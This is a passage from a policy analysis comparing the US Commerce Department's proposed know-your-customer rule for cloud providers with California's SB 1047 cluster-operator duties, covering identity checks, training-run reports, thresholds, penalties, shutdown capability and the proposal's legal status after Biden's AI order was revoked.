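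The exemption partly answers the objection that competent attackers can evade identity checks, because a provider may still notice what an attacker with a convincing false passport does with the server. But some commenters thought that any exemption would defeat the purpose of Trump's order. There is a case for that view too, because investigators have less to work with if a provider misses an attack and has not recorded the customer's identity. The i2Coalition wanted Commerce to promote industry-tested programmes of this kind before it brought in the rule.

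An exempt provider would still have had to report training runs and would still have been subject to the penalties, and Commerce could have revoked the exemption at any time. Because the reporting duty covered only foreign customers, the provider would have needed to know where its largest customers came from to know which runs to report. For a company that rented out large clusters, the exemption would therefore have removed a good deal of paperwork for small accounts but little of the work for big ones.

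### Cutting off a country or a customer

Trump's order also included a power to restrict access, which Commerce could have used through either of two "special measures". It could have prohibited or set conditions on accounts held by foreigners in a particular country if a significant number of people there were using American services for malicious activity or selling them to others who used them that way. It could have done the same to accounts held by a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct.

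The first measure is much less targeted than the second, because it would affect law-abiding businesses in the country as well as attackers. Before using either measure, Commerce had to consult several other departments and consider the effect on legitimate business, supply chains and American providers' ability to compete. Before acting against a country, it also had to consider whether the United States had a treaty with that country for sharing evidence, and how well the two had cooperated on investigations. Some commenters feared that even the possibility of these measures would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States.

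Commerce was inconsistent about when a measure would begin. According to the preamble, it would take effect 30 days after the department published its decision. Under the rule's text, it would take effect as soon as the Secretary issued the decision, but another provision gave providers 180 days to act. Trump's order also had a 180-day delay, but it ran from the final regulations, so the industry would have had one period to prepare, at the start. Commerce's delay ran from each decision, which would have given attackers six months' warning every time. Since a measure lapsed after 365 days unless the department extended it, providers might have had to apply it for only about 185 days.

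### Reporting a training run

The provisions discussed so far would have affected even hosting companies that had never rented out an AI chip. The training report was the part aimed at AI. A provider would have had to file one when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model.

Commerce borrowed its definition of knowledge from export control law. A provider knows a fact if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. Regulators can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards what it knows or deliberately avoids finding out. A provider therefore could not protect itself by declining to ask a foreign company why it wanted 50,000 chips. A provider with no warning signs would have been in a better position, but Commerce also used the phrase "knows or should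 know" when describing enforcement, which suggests a stricter standard.

In the simplest of the department's four examples, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines, and the provider has to report it.

In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and provides part of the investment as computing credits. The investor has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a qualifying model. The foreign company gets computing power even though there is no ordinary sale of cloud services. Without this example, a cloud company could have treated a partnership with a foreign AI developer as a matter for its investment team alone.

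In the third example, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. The planned model falls outside the definition, but changes to the training procedure, or new evidence about what the model can do, give the company reason to believe that it will qualify. The duty to report arises at that point, and the company could not rely on the original contract to avoid it. This matters because developers often revise their plans during a long project.

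In the last example, the American company again trains a qualifying model for a foreign client, but on equipment in a building someone else owns. Only the company doing the training, not the building's owner, has to report. Data centre landlords typically provide space, electricity and cooling, and may know very little about what their tenants' machines are doing.

A provider would have had 15 days to file its report. Because the definition of a transaction included proposed deals, the duty to report could have arisen before the customer had paid for anything. The form's questions about "anticipated" start and end dates also show that Commerce hoped to learn of training runs in advance. But the provider could have let training begin the day it filed, without waiting for a reply, unless Commerce had already imposed a special measure on the customer.

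Reports about a reseller's customers had to pass through the American provider, and the deadlines could conflict. Suppose a foreign reseller made a deal on 1 March but realised only on 21 March that the customer would train a qualifying model. The reseller would have until 5 April, 15 days after the discovery, to tell the provider, but the provider would have to file with Commerce by 31 March, 30 days after the transaction. Any final rule would have needed to correct this conflict.

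### What the report contained

The report had to identify the customer in much the same detail as the CIP, including its ultimate beneficial owner. The provider had to estimate the number of operations in the training run, give the run's expected dates and describe the training practices, including the type of chip. The provider also had to report how the weights would be protected against theft, and whether anyone had gained unauthorised access to weights or source code in the previous four years.

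The department's preamble described a much shorter report, giving only the customer's identifying details and the fact that a training run existed. A provider can estimate the operations and dates from its own contract, but it has no independent way to learn about a foreign developer's past security failures. It would have had to ask the developer and then certify to the government that the report was true, correct and complete. It would have had 15 days to correct any mistake it later learned of, and 15 days to answer any further questions from Commerce.

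These details suggest that the department was concerned about theft of model weights as well as about the customer. A foreign company with no hostile intentions could train a model capable of helping hackers, then store the weights carelessly and lose them to someone who would misuse them.

In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks as an important step despite their limitations. But they advised Commerce to hold back the AI provisions until it had persuaded American allies to adopt complementary rules. Waiting makes practical sense, because without those rules a foreign developer that did not want the US government to know about its model could rent from a European or Asian provider, and the United States would lose both the report and the business.

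### Which models counted

These requirements depended on what counted as a large AI model, and the proposal set no numerical threshold. A model had to have the "technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other technical parameters of concern. It also had to have capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up passwords, choosing targets or spreading disinformation.

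A dual-use foundation model was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). It also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or be easy to modify so that it did. A model that met these criteria still counted even if it had safeguards against misuse.

A provider could not have applied this test to a model that did not yet exist. Even the developer might not know before training what the model could do. Commerce therefore planned to publish interpretive rules later with measurable conditions, which could include a threshold for the computing power used in training. Any model that met the conditions would be treated as meeting the test. The department committed to updating them as the technology changed.

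Until Commerce did so, Biden's order supplied an interim test. A model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre, with connections of over 100 gigabits per second and the same peak speed as in SB 1047. The order set no cost condition, but it made the cluster's speed part of the test for the model itself. A model that a foreign developer trained on a slower cluster, such as one of 20,000 H100 chips, would therefore have fallen outside the federal definition, though SB 1047 would still have covered it.

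The proposal left the computing threshold to later interpretive rules, which agencies can generally issue without the public notice and comment that an ordinary regulation requires. Commerce could therefore respond quickly if developers found a way to build dangerous models with less computing power. But providers commenting in early 2024 had to judge the reporting duty without knowing how many of their customers it would cover or how soon Commerce might change the threshold.

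### Penalties

The proposal used IEEPA's penalties, including a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction behind the violation, whichever was greater. A hosting company that rented a cheap server to the student in Lisbon without checking her identity would have faced at most the fixed sum. A provider that failed to report a $139 million training run would have faced up to $278 million, more than 5,000 times the $50,000 that SB 1047 set for a cluster operator's first violation.

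The rule would have made it a violation to operate without a customer identification programme, to miss a report or certification, to keep dealing with a reseller that had no such programme, or to mislead the department. Helping someone else do any of these would also have been a violation. Before a civil penalty became final, the company would have had 30 days to contest it, and the Secretary another 30 to decide.

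Wilful violations would have been crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce expected unintentional violations to lead more likely to civil penalties. Because providers could be punished for honest mistakes and the standard for identity checks was vague, cautious providers would have had a reason to collect more information than they needed.

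### What became of the proposal

Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, and the White House (2025) reported the revocation to Congress on 17 March in a letter that cited IEEPA. He did not then revoke his own 2021 order, Executive Order 13984. The list in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) starts with the next order, Executive Order 13985 of 20 January 2021. According to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), issued in March, Trump rescinded 78 orders and memoranda in January, all of them Biden's. Order 13984 therefore appears to remain in force.

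The two halves of the proposal are consequently in different legal positions.

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Position after 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and certifications by US providers | 13984, section 1 | Order remains |
| Exemptions for US providers | 13984, section 1(c) | Order remains |
| Special measures | 13984, section 2 | Order remains |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 14110, section 4.2(d) | Specific order revoked, with a possible basis in 13984 |
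| Training reports | 14110, section 4.2(c) | Specific order revoked |

Commerce could make a fair case for keeping the reseller checks. Trump's order named foreign resellers as part of the problem and called for procedures to verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", a phrase that fits a reseller's customers well. The order also let Commerce use all the president's IEEPA powers to carry out the order's purposes.

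The training reports are harder to defend on that basis. Trump's order dealt with the identity and conduct of people who use rented servers for attacks, and did not mention AI. Commerce might argue that a report on a foreigner training a hacking model serves the same purpose, and its proposal's formal list of legal authorities does cite Trump's Order 13984 but not Biden's Order 14110. But Commerce attributed the reports to Biden's order in the preamble, so it would be relying on a justification it had not given the public in 2024. The revocation of Biden's order also removed the interim threshold of 10^26 operations, leaving the reporting duty with no measurable trigger unless Commerce wrote one. IEEPA has not changed, so a president could order such reports again.

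The part of the proposal closest to SB 1047 has therefore lost its clearest legal basis. If Commerce finalized only what Order 13984 still supports, the Lisbon student would have to identify herself, but a provider would not have to tell the government that a foreign company was training a frontier model.

Revoking the order did not withdraw the proposed rule, because withdrawal requires a decision by the department. As of October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Commerce has issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. Readers can check docket DOC-2021-0007 and the entry for regulation number 0694-AJ35 in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's public list of planned rules. The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) distinguishes active proposals from long-term ones, on which an agency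 expects no action within twelve months, and from completed or withdrawn ones.

Commerce could still be planning to issue the rule even if the agenda did not list it. Agencies can omit rules on military and foreign affairs functions, and the spring 2023 edition left out the cloud rule only months before Commerce sent its draft to the White House. An active entry would also be weak evidence that a final rule was coming, since agencies don't have to keep to the dates they list. A final rule would also have to comply with a January 2025 order that requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one, unless Commerce could claim a national security exception.

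## Which providers and customers would have fallen under both?

The biggest American cloud companies would have fallen under both rules, but very few of their customers would have. The Commerce rule covered foreign customers of almost any size. Section 22604 of SB 1047 covered customers of any nationality if they used enough of a large cluster to train a covered model. Only foreign customers using that much computing power would have fallen under both.

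### A wide rule and a narrow one

The Department of Commerce wanted its definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to cover whatever an attacker might rent. Besides free trials and content delivery networks, it included proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic, and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into a server's numerical address. It excluded domain name registration because registering a name doesn't provide processing, storage or networking.

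Some of these services fit the definition poorly, since a shop that pays a content delivery network to store its photographs usually runs no software of its own there. The line between IaaS and ready-made applications was also unclear. In 2021, some commenters had asked Commerce to exclude companies that sold applications, or platforms for building them, but no IaaS. The definition excluded them in principle, but a company that sold both kinds of product would have had to decide, product by product, which were IaaS.

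Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure is a core group of IaaS providers. The higher one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though Commerce thought most of them did not resell IaaS. To estimate the cost, it assumed that between 20 and 1,837 companies would each run identity checks on 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, or between 2,000 and 1.8 million accounts in total. The low end is hard to believe, since a single large cloud company probably signs up far more than 2,000 foreign customers a year.

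Section 22604 applied to far fewer companies, because few own a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. The bill's definition of a "person" also limited the section to nongovernmental operators, so a state agency that ran a large cluster would have had no duty to question its users. That could have left out CalCompute, the public cloud cluster the bill proposed, unless a private contractor operated it. The exclusion mattered less in 2024 than it would have a few years earlier. In a dataset of AI supercomputers compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute, industry owned about 40 percent of the computing power in 2019 and 80 percent by 2025.

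Section 22604 set no territorial limit. Read literally, it covered a cluster in Paris as well as one in San Jose, though a court would probably have looked for some connection with California.

For a customer that rents from an American company, the two scopes combine as follows.

| Customer | Ordinary use | Enough of a large cluster to train a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | Commerce rule only | Both |
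| American, with American owners | Neither, once the provider has established this | SB 1047 only |

The providers overlapped much more than the customers. The five companies that Egan and Heim named as able to supply a cluster for a frontier model are all American, so each would have needed a federal customer identification programme and, for any cluster that met California's definition, policies under section 22604. Such a company might have had many customers under the federal programme and a few under the Californian policies, but none under both. Most of the small resellers in Commerce's estimate would never have operated a cluster of that size.

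### What California took from Biden's order

SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster comes almost word for word from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed about three months before Wiener introduced the bill. Both texts describe machines "transitively connected by data center networking" of over 100 gigabits per second. Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of other machines links them.

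Biden's order used the definition to help decide who had to report to the government. It directed Commerce to require any company that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to disclose the cluster's location and total computing power. The definition was also part of the interim test for a large AI model. California's bill used it to decide which companies would have to question their customers.

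| Condition | Interim federal test for a large AI model | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model |
| Cost | None | Over $100 million, or over $10 million for fine-tuning |
| Cluster's theoretical peak | 10^20 operations per second | At least 10^20 operations per second |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 100 gigabits per second |
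| Location of the machines | A single data centre | No condition |

California's most important change to the cluster definition was dropping the requirement that the machines share a data centre. Suppose a cloud company has two neighbouring buildings with 30,000 H100 chips in each, joined by a fast link. Measured in the faster 8-bit format, the two buildings together reach 10^20 operations per second, but neither does alone. They could have formed one cluster under SB 1047 but were two smaller ones under the order, so a foreign laboratory that spread its training across both would have fallen outside the interim test.

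The Californian wording would probably have stayed applicable for longer, since a developer that runs out of space or electricity in one building has a reason to use a second. But the legislature kept the phrase "data center networking" without defining it. A cable between two halls on the same campus presumably qualifies, while a fibre link between two cities might not, however fast, because it is not obviously part of a data centre's network.

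SB 1047's cost condition worked in the opposite direction, because cheaper computing could have taken a training run out of the bill's scope while the run still met the federal test. Fewer customers would then have fallen under both, even if neither threshold had changed.

Commerce's proposal was less clear about fine-tuning. Its definition of training was broad enough to include fine-tuning, but its interim test was only whether a model "requires" more than 10^26 operations. If a foreign customer slightly fine-tuned a model that had already used that many, a provider could have counted all the operations used to train the model or only the new ones. Counting them all would have made tiny jobs reportable if they ran on a large enough cluster. California avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.

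California also left out the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. Developers had to report these models to the government above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, a customer could reach that total with 100 chips in 29 days, at a cost of about $139,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster operator applying this threshold would have had to question many more customers, including university biologists. The order did not apply it to cloud customers either, so adding it to California's bill would not have enlarged the group covered by both sets of rules.

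### Applying both texts

Section 22604 would have fully covered an American-owned laboratory that rented 100,000 H100s for two months to train a frontier model. The Commerce rule would have exempted the laboratory's account once the provider had verified that the laboratory was American.

The case is harder if the laboratory is training the model for a client in Japan. The proposal's reporting section covered training "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, but another provision exempted accounts opened for the use of verified US persons from all the rules, including the reporting section. In Commerce's examples of an American company training for a foreign client, the company appears to control the machines itself. Because the examples do not settle whether training on rented machines would have to be reported, a cautious provider would have reported the run.

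A French laboratory renting the same cluster from the same company would normally fall under both rules. The provider would verify the laboratory's identity and report the training run to Commerce, and would also question the laboratory under section 22604. But the federal definition of a US person included "any person located in the United States", and "person" included companies. Commerce did not explain when a company counts as located in the United States. If an office in San Francisco was enough, the French laboratory could have claimed to be a US person and avoided the federal checks. Commerce cannot have intended this, and a provider would have been unwise to rely on it.

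The laboratory could also have rented through a new Delaware subsidiary. The subsidiary would have been a US person, and the French parent would not have been a beneficial owner, since only individuals could be. The provider would have had to check whether any individual abroad was a beneficial owner. If the parent had many small shareholders, that would have depended on the undefined phrase "substantial control". Using a subsidiary would not have helped the laboratory under SB 1047, because the cluster would have been just as large.

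A small foreign customer, such as a Nairobi shop renting one small server for its website, would have faced only the federal identity checks. If the shop used a ready-made e-commerce platform instead, it might not have been an IaaS customer.

A US start-up with a foreign founder in Berlin who owns 30 percent would have fallen under the proposed federal rule even if it rented only a small server. If it rented a frontier-scale cluster, it is unclear whether the provider would also have had to file a training report, because that duty applied to transactions by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and the start-up is American. Yet the report form required the name of the foreign customer "or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", which suggests that Commerce expected some reports on American companies. The founder's stake would have made no difference under SB 1047, whose requirements did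 not depend on ownership.

If a foreign national working in California rented a server in her own name, the provider would have needed to establish only where she was, because her location made her a US person under the Commerce proposal. Once the provider had verified the account as American, no other part of the rule applied to it, including the duty to recheck customers' details. In the preamble, Commerce brought an exempt account back under the rule if it gained a foreign beneficial owner or if someone resold part of it to a foreigner, but the proposal did not explain what would happen if the account holder moved abroad and kept the account. Under SB 1047, neither her nationality nor her address mattered.

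The federal proposal covered customers of foreign resellers much more fully than SB 1047 did, since it provided for both identity checks and training reports. SB 1047 did not mention resellers or define "customer". If a reseller in Singapore took 100,000 chips and let one developer use them all, the cluster operator might have had to question only the reseller, which could truthfully say its business purpose was resale. If the reseller split the chips among fifty clients, the operator might have had to apply the bill's know-your-customer section to the reseller even though none of the clients could train a covered model. The reseller could perhaps have counted as a cluster operator too, but only if selling access to someone else's machines amounts to operating them.

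The Commerce rule would have covered a US cloud company's foreign branches as providers, but not its foreign subsidiaries, because a branch is legally part of the American company and a subsidiary is a separate company. An Irish subsidiary renting out its own data centre in Dublin would have been outside the rule, and a French laboratory could have used it without any federal check.

An Irish subsidiary that sells time on machines owned by its American parent is a harder case. Under Commerce's proposal, a foreign reseller had to have an account with a provider, but an "account" was defined as a formal business relationship in which the parties recorded their transactions. An agreement between parent and subsidiary could meet that definition. Commerce discussed subsidiaries only as possible providers, not as resellers, so a final rule would have needed to clear this up. Otherwise, a cloud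 company could have removed its European customers from the rule by changing which of its companies signed the contract. Under SB 1047, the subsidiary would have been an operator if it ran a large enough cluster, though it was unclear whether the bill covered clusters outside California.

Neither section 22604 nor the Commerce rule would have applied to a developer training on its own machines, because there would have been no transaction between a cloud provider and a customer. The developer would still have had its duties under the rest of SB 1047.

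If an American cloud company owned a London subsidiary that developed models on the parent's cluster, the parent might have had to report its own group's training run under the Commerce proposal, because the subsidiary is a foreign person and the computing power may count as a transfer of value. Section 22604 of SB 1047 would have applied only if a subsidiary can be a "customer". An operator could reasonably have argued that it cannot, at least where no contract or payment exists.

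### How many customers would both have reached?

Probably nobody would have fallen under both texts when they were written, since the Assembly committee believed in mid-2024 that nobody had yet trained a covered model. Developers have since trained models with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (30 May 2025) projected 10 notable models above that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. These projections count AI models rather than cloud customers.

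The figures for individual models are also uncertain. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from the American company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It estimates that Claude Opus 4, from the American company Anthropic, used 1.5 × 10^26, but marks this figure as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The threshold falls within that range. Leading developers rarely publish the number, so newer models may have used more than Grok 4.

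Most of these developers are American. Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training computation for frontier models, in data through 7 August 2026. The chart totals operations, not models, so it cannot show how many foreign developers passed 10^26. A rough substitute is Epoch's estimate that the United States held about 75 percent of the computing power in its supercomputer dataset, and China 15 percent. If foreign developers likewise accounted for a quarter of the 10 models projected for 2026, they would produce two or three.

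Some of those developers would have used their own machines or rented from a company in their own country. The available figures do not separate them clearly. Epoch AI says its estimates of leading developers' computing power, updated on 9 September 2026, cover what they "rent or use". Chinese developers had a particular reason to rent from American companies, given the gap that Egan and Heim saw in the chip export controls, but those companies could cut them off.

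A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore that zero to three foreign developers would train a covered model on rented American clusters, and zero would not be surprising. Applying the same one-quarter share to Epoch's projection for 2030 gives about 50 foreign models. The number of foreign developers using rented American clusters would be smaller, because some models would be trained elsewhere and some developers would train several.

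This method misses foreign companies that rent a huge cluster to run a finished model without training anything. The Commerce rule would have required identity checks on these customers, and section 22604 might also have covered them because of the amount of computing power they used, but no training report would have been required. If AI services with very large numbers of users grow outside the United States, such customers could outnumber the foreign developers.

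The estimate also depends on thresholds that federal and California officials could have changed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If both governments had lowered their thresholds to that level, the number of customers covered by both rules could have grown from a few to several dozen, although California's $100 million cost condition would have excluded most of the smaller runs.

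## Were the two rules meant to prevent the same harm?

The harms the two rules were meant to prevent overlapped only in part. The Commerce Department wanted to identify the people behind foreign cyberattacks and, later, foreigners who might train AI models to help with such attacks. California's legislators wanted to keep very powerful models from contributing to a catastrophe, whoever built them. Both aims covered AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, though California was concerned only with the worst ones.

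### Foreign hackers

Attackers who rent an American server can abandon it before investigators learn who they are. The Department of Commerce said this also makes it harder for officials to identify victims and help them defend their networks. It worried about attackers who steal health records and trade secrets, alter data in financial markets or satellite control systems, or overwhelm a service until it stops working.

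The Commerce Department expected the main benefit of identity checks to be attribution, or tracing an attack to whoever carried it out. It did not estimate how many attacks the checks would prevent, and it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

This purpose explains why the rule covered such small customers. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so a threshold like California's would have left out most of the accounts that worried the department. Commerce also considered exempting small providers but decided against it because attackers could use even a small company's services to attack the wider network.

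The rule covered AI training because of Biden's order. Commerce presented large AI models as another tool for the same attackers, who could use them, for instance, to corrupt other models' training data or remotely control hijacked machines. The department also justified the rule by quoting a passage from the order about fraud, bias and lost jobs, but the rule did not address bias or jobs.

Commerce's definition of a large AI model was also limited to the cyber threat. A model that could help design a pathogen but was useless for hacking would have fallen outside it. For general-purpose models as large as those in the interim test, this limit would have mattered little, because nearly all of them can write code. Once Commerce had received a training report, it could also have asked the provider for more information about any activity or risk that raised national security concerns, not just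 hacking.

### Catastrophes from any source

SB 1047 was built around a list of "critical harms". The California Legislature counted a harm as critical if a covered model, or a derivative of one, caused or materially enabled:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that resulted in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
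- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. For example, harm caused using information that a model repeated from a public chemistry textbook would not have counted, however severe it was.

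The cyberattack item is the clearest overlap with the federal proposal, but it is narrow. The Commerce Department wanted to trace the kind of attack that might cost a hospital chain $50 million. California's bill would have covered such an attack only if it also caused mass casualties, because the damage is well below the bill's $500 million threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, called that threshold remarkably high and doubted that developers could test for it. The legislature kept the figure but later added mass casualties as an alternative.

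Section 22604 did not mention critical harms, so a cluster operator could leave it to the developer to assess a model's dangers. The section used computing power as a proxy for danger. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, defended this in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill's March version. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with the number of operations used to train it. Safety tests on the largest models so far had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. A model with ten times as much training might have such capabilities, and nobody could rule that out without testing it.

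That is a reasonable case for making developers test their models. It supports the operator's duties less directly, because identifying a customer doesn't test the customer's model. The operator's records could only show that someone had a model that needed testing.

Wiener's separate reason for the customer checks was to help prevent misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries", which is close to the federal purpose. But the text did little about adversaries, since it did not require operators to ask for a customer's nationality, address or owners, or to check its name against a sanctions list. A front company for a foreign military could have satisfied the section with its own name, a plausible business purpose and a working bank account.

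The pricing rules that the legislature dropped in August were meant to protect competition. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the computing power and the large models that start-ups needed, and could favour businesses they owned. The operator's remaining duties were meant only to protect safety and security.

### Who would have heard about a customer

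Providers would have sent training reports to Commerce automatically but handed over customers' identity records only when an investigator needed them. This difference suits the two federal concerns, attacks and AI training. After an attack, the police can trace one account and ask for its records. A training run gives no such signal, so the department would have learned of it only if someone had to report it.

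Under SB 1047, California would have gotten its information mainly from developers. Besides the statement of compliance, the bill required a developer to send the Attorney General redacted copies of its safety protocol and audit report, and to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. The operator's records were only a check on these filings, so it was enough for the state to get them on request.

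This arrangement works for a developer that files somewhat misleading information, but it works badly for the "malicious actors" in Wiener's explanation, who would file nothing. Commerce's automatic reports would have worked better against them, and California could have asked operators for a one-page notice whenever a customer said it intended to train a covered model.

### Blocking a customer or stopping a model

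The two governments would also have had different powers once they knew about a customer. Commerce could have used its special measures to restrict the accounts of a foreign person, or of foreigners in an entire country. California could have enforced developers' duties, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Every cluster operator would also have been able to shut down a customer's computing.

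The special measures were much better suited to restricting hackers than AI developers. To restrict one foreign person, the Secretary of Commerce had to find a pattern of conduct linked to malicious cyber activity. Suppose a new company in Singapore, with no record of wrongdoing, rented 60,000 chips to train a large AI model. The provider would have reported the run, and Commerce could have asked follow-up questions. But without a pattern of conduct, Commerce would have had no clear ground for a special measure, even if the model was alarming.

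The department might have argued that training a model for hacking was itself malicious activity, but it would have needed evidence of what the company intended. Without that evidence, it would have had to use other powers, such as sanctions, which the proposal left intact. The training report would therefore have served mostly to inform the department.

In 2021, some commenters doubted that special measures would achieve their purpose, and others suggested limiting the burden by using existing powers, such as the Treasury's sanctions procedures. Commerce drew on the Treasury's procedures when it designed the measures but kept them as a separate tool.

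California's shutdown capability was meant for a different kind of emergency. The bill's list of safety incidents included a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and the failure of its controls. In such a case, knowing the customer's name would help only if someone could also stop the machines. In its June analysis for the California Legislature, the Assembly's privacy committee wrote of shutting down "rogue models" and quoted a warning from current and former employees of AI companies about losing control of autonomous systems.

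| | Special measure | Operator's shutdown capability |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A foreign person, or foreigners in a country | Machines training or running a customer's models |
| Ground for using it | Malicious cyber activity | None specified |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments | Not specified |
| Speed | Providers have 180 days to act | Prompt |
| American customers | Not covered | Covered |

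Neither tool could have replaced the other. A special measure would not have stopped a runaway model at a legitimate company in Oregon, and an operator that switched off a hacker's machines would not have kept the hacker from opening an account elsewhere.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the shutdown requirement would make developers build a kill switch into their models and take responsibility for uses they could not control. It argued that this would discourage them from publishing models for others to modify. The committee responded by redefining a full shutdown to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control and to let developers put the capability in the hardware instead of the model.

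That answer made the operator's switch more important. If a company downloaded a published covered model and modified it on a rented cluster, the developer no longer had to be able to stop that copy, but the cluster operator might have had to. The section would not have covered a copy running on a few dozen chips, which fell below its threshold. The switch also could not have affected any copy the customer had saved elsewhere.

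### The arguments over the bill

The opponents quoted in the two committees' analyses attacked the bill's overall approach and the duties it placed on developers. They said almost nothing about identifying customers, but three of their arguments are also relevant to section 22604.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill addressed "imagined threats." The committee replied that industry leaders had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also quoted two of the field's most cited researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in support of the bill. Their support shows that the concern was serious, but not that a cloud company's questionnaire would reduce the danger. The federal proposal was easier to justify on this point because foreign hackers were already renting American servers.

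A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that small models could be as dangerous as large ones, much as Newsom later did in his veto message. Wiener replied that capability generally grows with training, and that a high threshold spared nearly all start-ups. Both points can be true. A threshold based on computing power will miss some dangerous models, but a cloud company that had to question every customer would learn very little from most of the answers.

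The coalition also wanted national consistency. It argued that states should follow federal guidance on issues that cross borders, that Biden's order already made developers report large training runs and share safety tests, and that a patchwork of state laws would add burdens without making anyone much safer. Wiener answered that joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt, which gave California "an indispensable role". His reply looks stronger in hindsight because, less than four months after Newsom vetoed the bill, Trump revoked the order the coalition had relied on. A state law would have survived the change of president, though Congress could still have overridden it.

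### Did California fill a federal gap?

In principle, the two rules complemented each other. Commerce's proposal would have required checks on foreign customers, and SB 1047 would have covered the American developers that the federal rule did not cover. Most frontier developers are American, so a rule limited to foreign customers would miss most of the training runs that could produce the models SB 1047 was meant to address.

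The opposing view is that screening customers for national security is a federal task. Commerce could consult the intelligence agencies, the Treasury and the State Department before it acted against a foreign customer. California's Attorney General had no comparable sources and no power to restrict someone for being a hostile state's agent. For a foreign customer, section 22604 would have required a less detailed version of the records that the provider already had to keep for Commerce.

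Several cases show where each view holds.

| Case | What the Commerce rule would have added | What section 22604 would have added |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign hacker rents one server | A verified identity and a possible special measure | Nothing |
| A foreign company rents a cluster to train a frontier model | A verified identity and a training report | A stated purpose, an assessment of intent and an off switch |
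| An American company does the same | Proof that it is American | A stated purpose, an assessment of intent and an off switch |
| An American rents a few chips to strip a model's safeguards | Proof that the person is American | Nothing |
| A developer trains on its own cluster | Nothing | Nothing |

California's section would have added the most in the case of the American company. Even there, the gap it would have filled was smaller in 2024 than it first appears, because Biden's order already required the leading developers and the owners of very large clusters to report to the government. After the order was revoked, the operator's records might have been the only account of the training run that any government could demand from a cloud company.

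The argument that California added little for foreign customers is mostly right about identification, but it leaves out the shutdown capability, which the federal proposal lacked. The two texts complemented each other more through that capability and the different customers they covered than through any shared scheme for screening adversaries. The last two rows show that neither text would have addressed some of the harms that worried both governments.

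### Keeping computing power from rivals

Some advocates of customer checks had a third purpose in mind, to stop rival states, above all China, from using advanced American chips. Neither the bill nor the proposal was designed for this. Under the Commerce proposal, a Chinese company with no history of hacking could have passed the identity check and rented a frontier-scale cluster, as long as the provider filed its report.

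Export controls are the usual tool for denying access, but they were written for goods and information that leave the country. If a developer in Shanghai sends work to a chip in Virginia, the chip stays in Virginia. Commerce has held since 2009 that providing computing capacity is a service and not an export. Egan and Heim noticed this gap in 2023. The customer may still need a licence for controlled software or technical data, and US persons may not support certain military and weapons work.

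Commerce partly addressed it in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025. The rule extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies. It also put the first export controls on model weights, covering unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer that trained such a model on rented American machines would have needed a licence to take the weights home. A provider would therefore have had good reason to find out where a customer training a very large model was headquartered.

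Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

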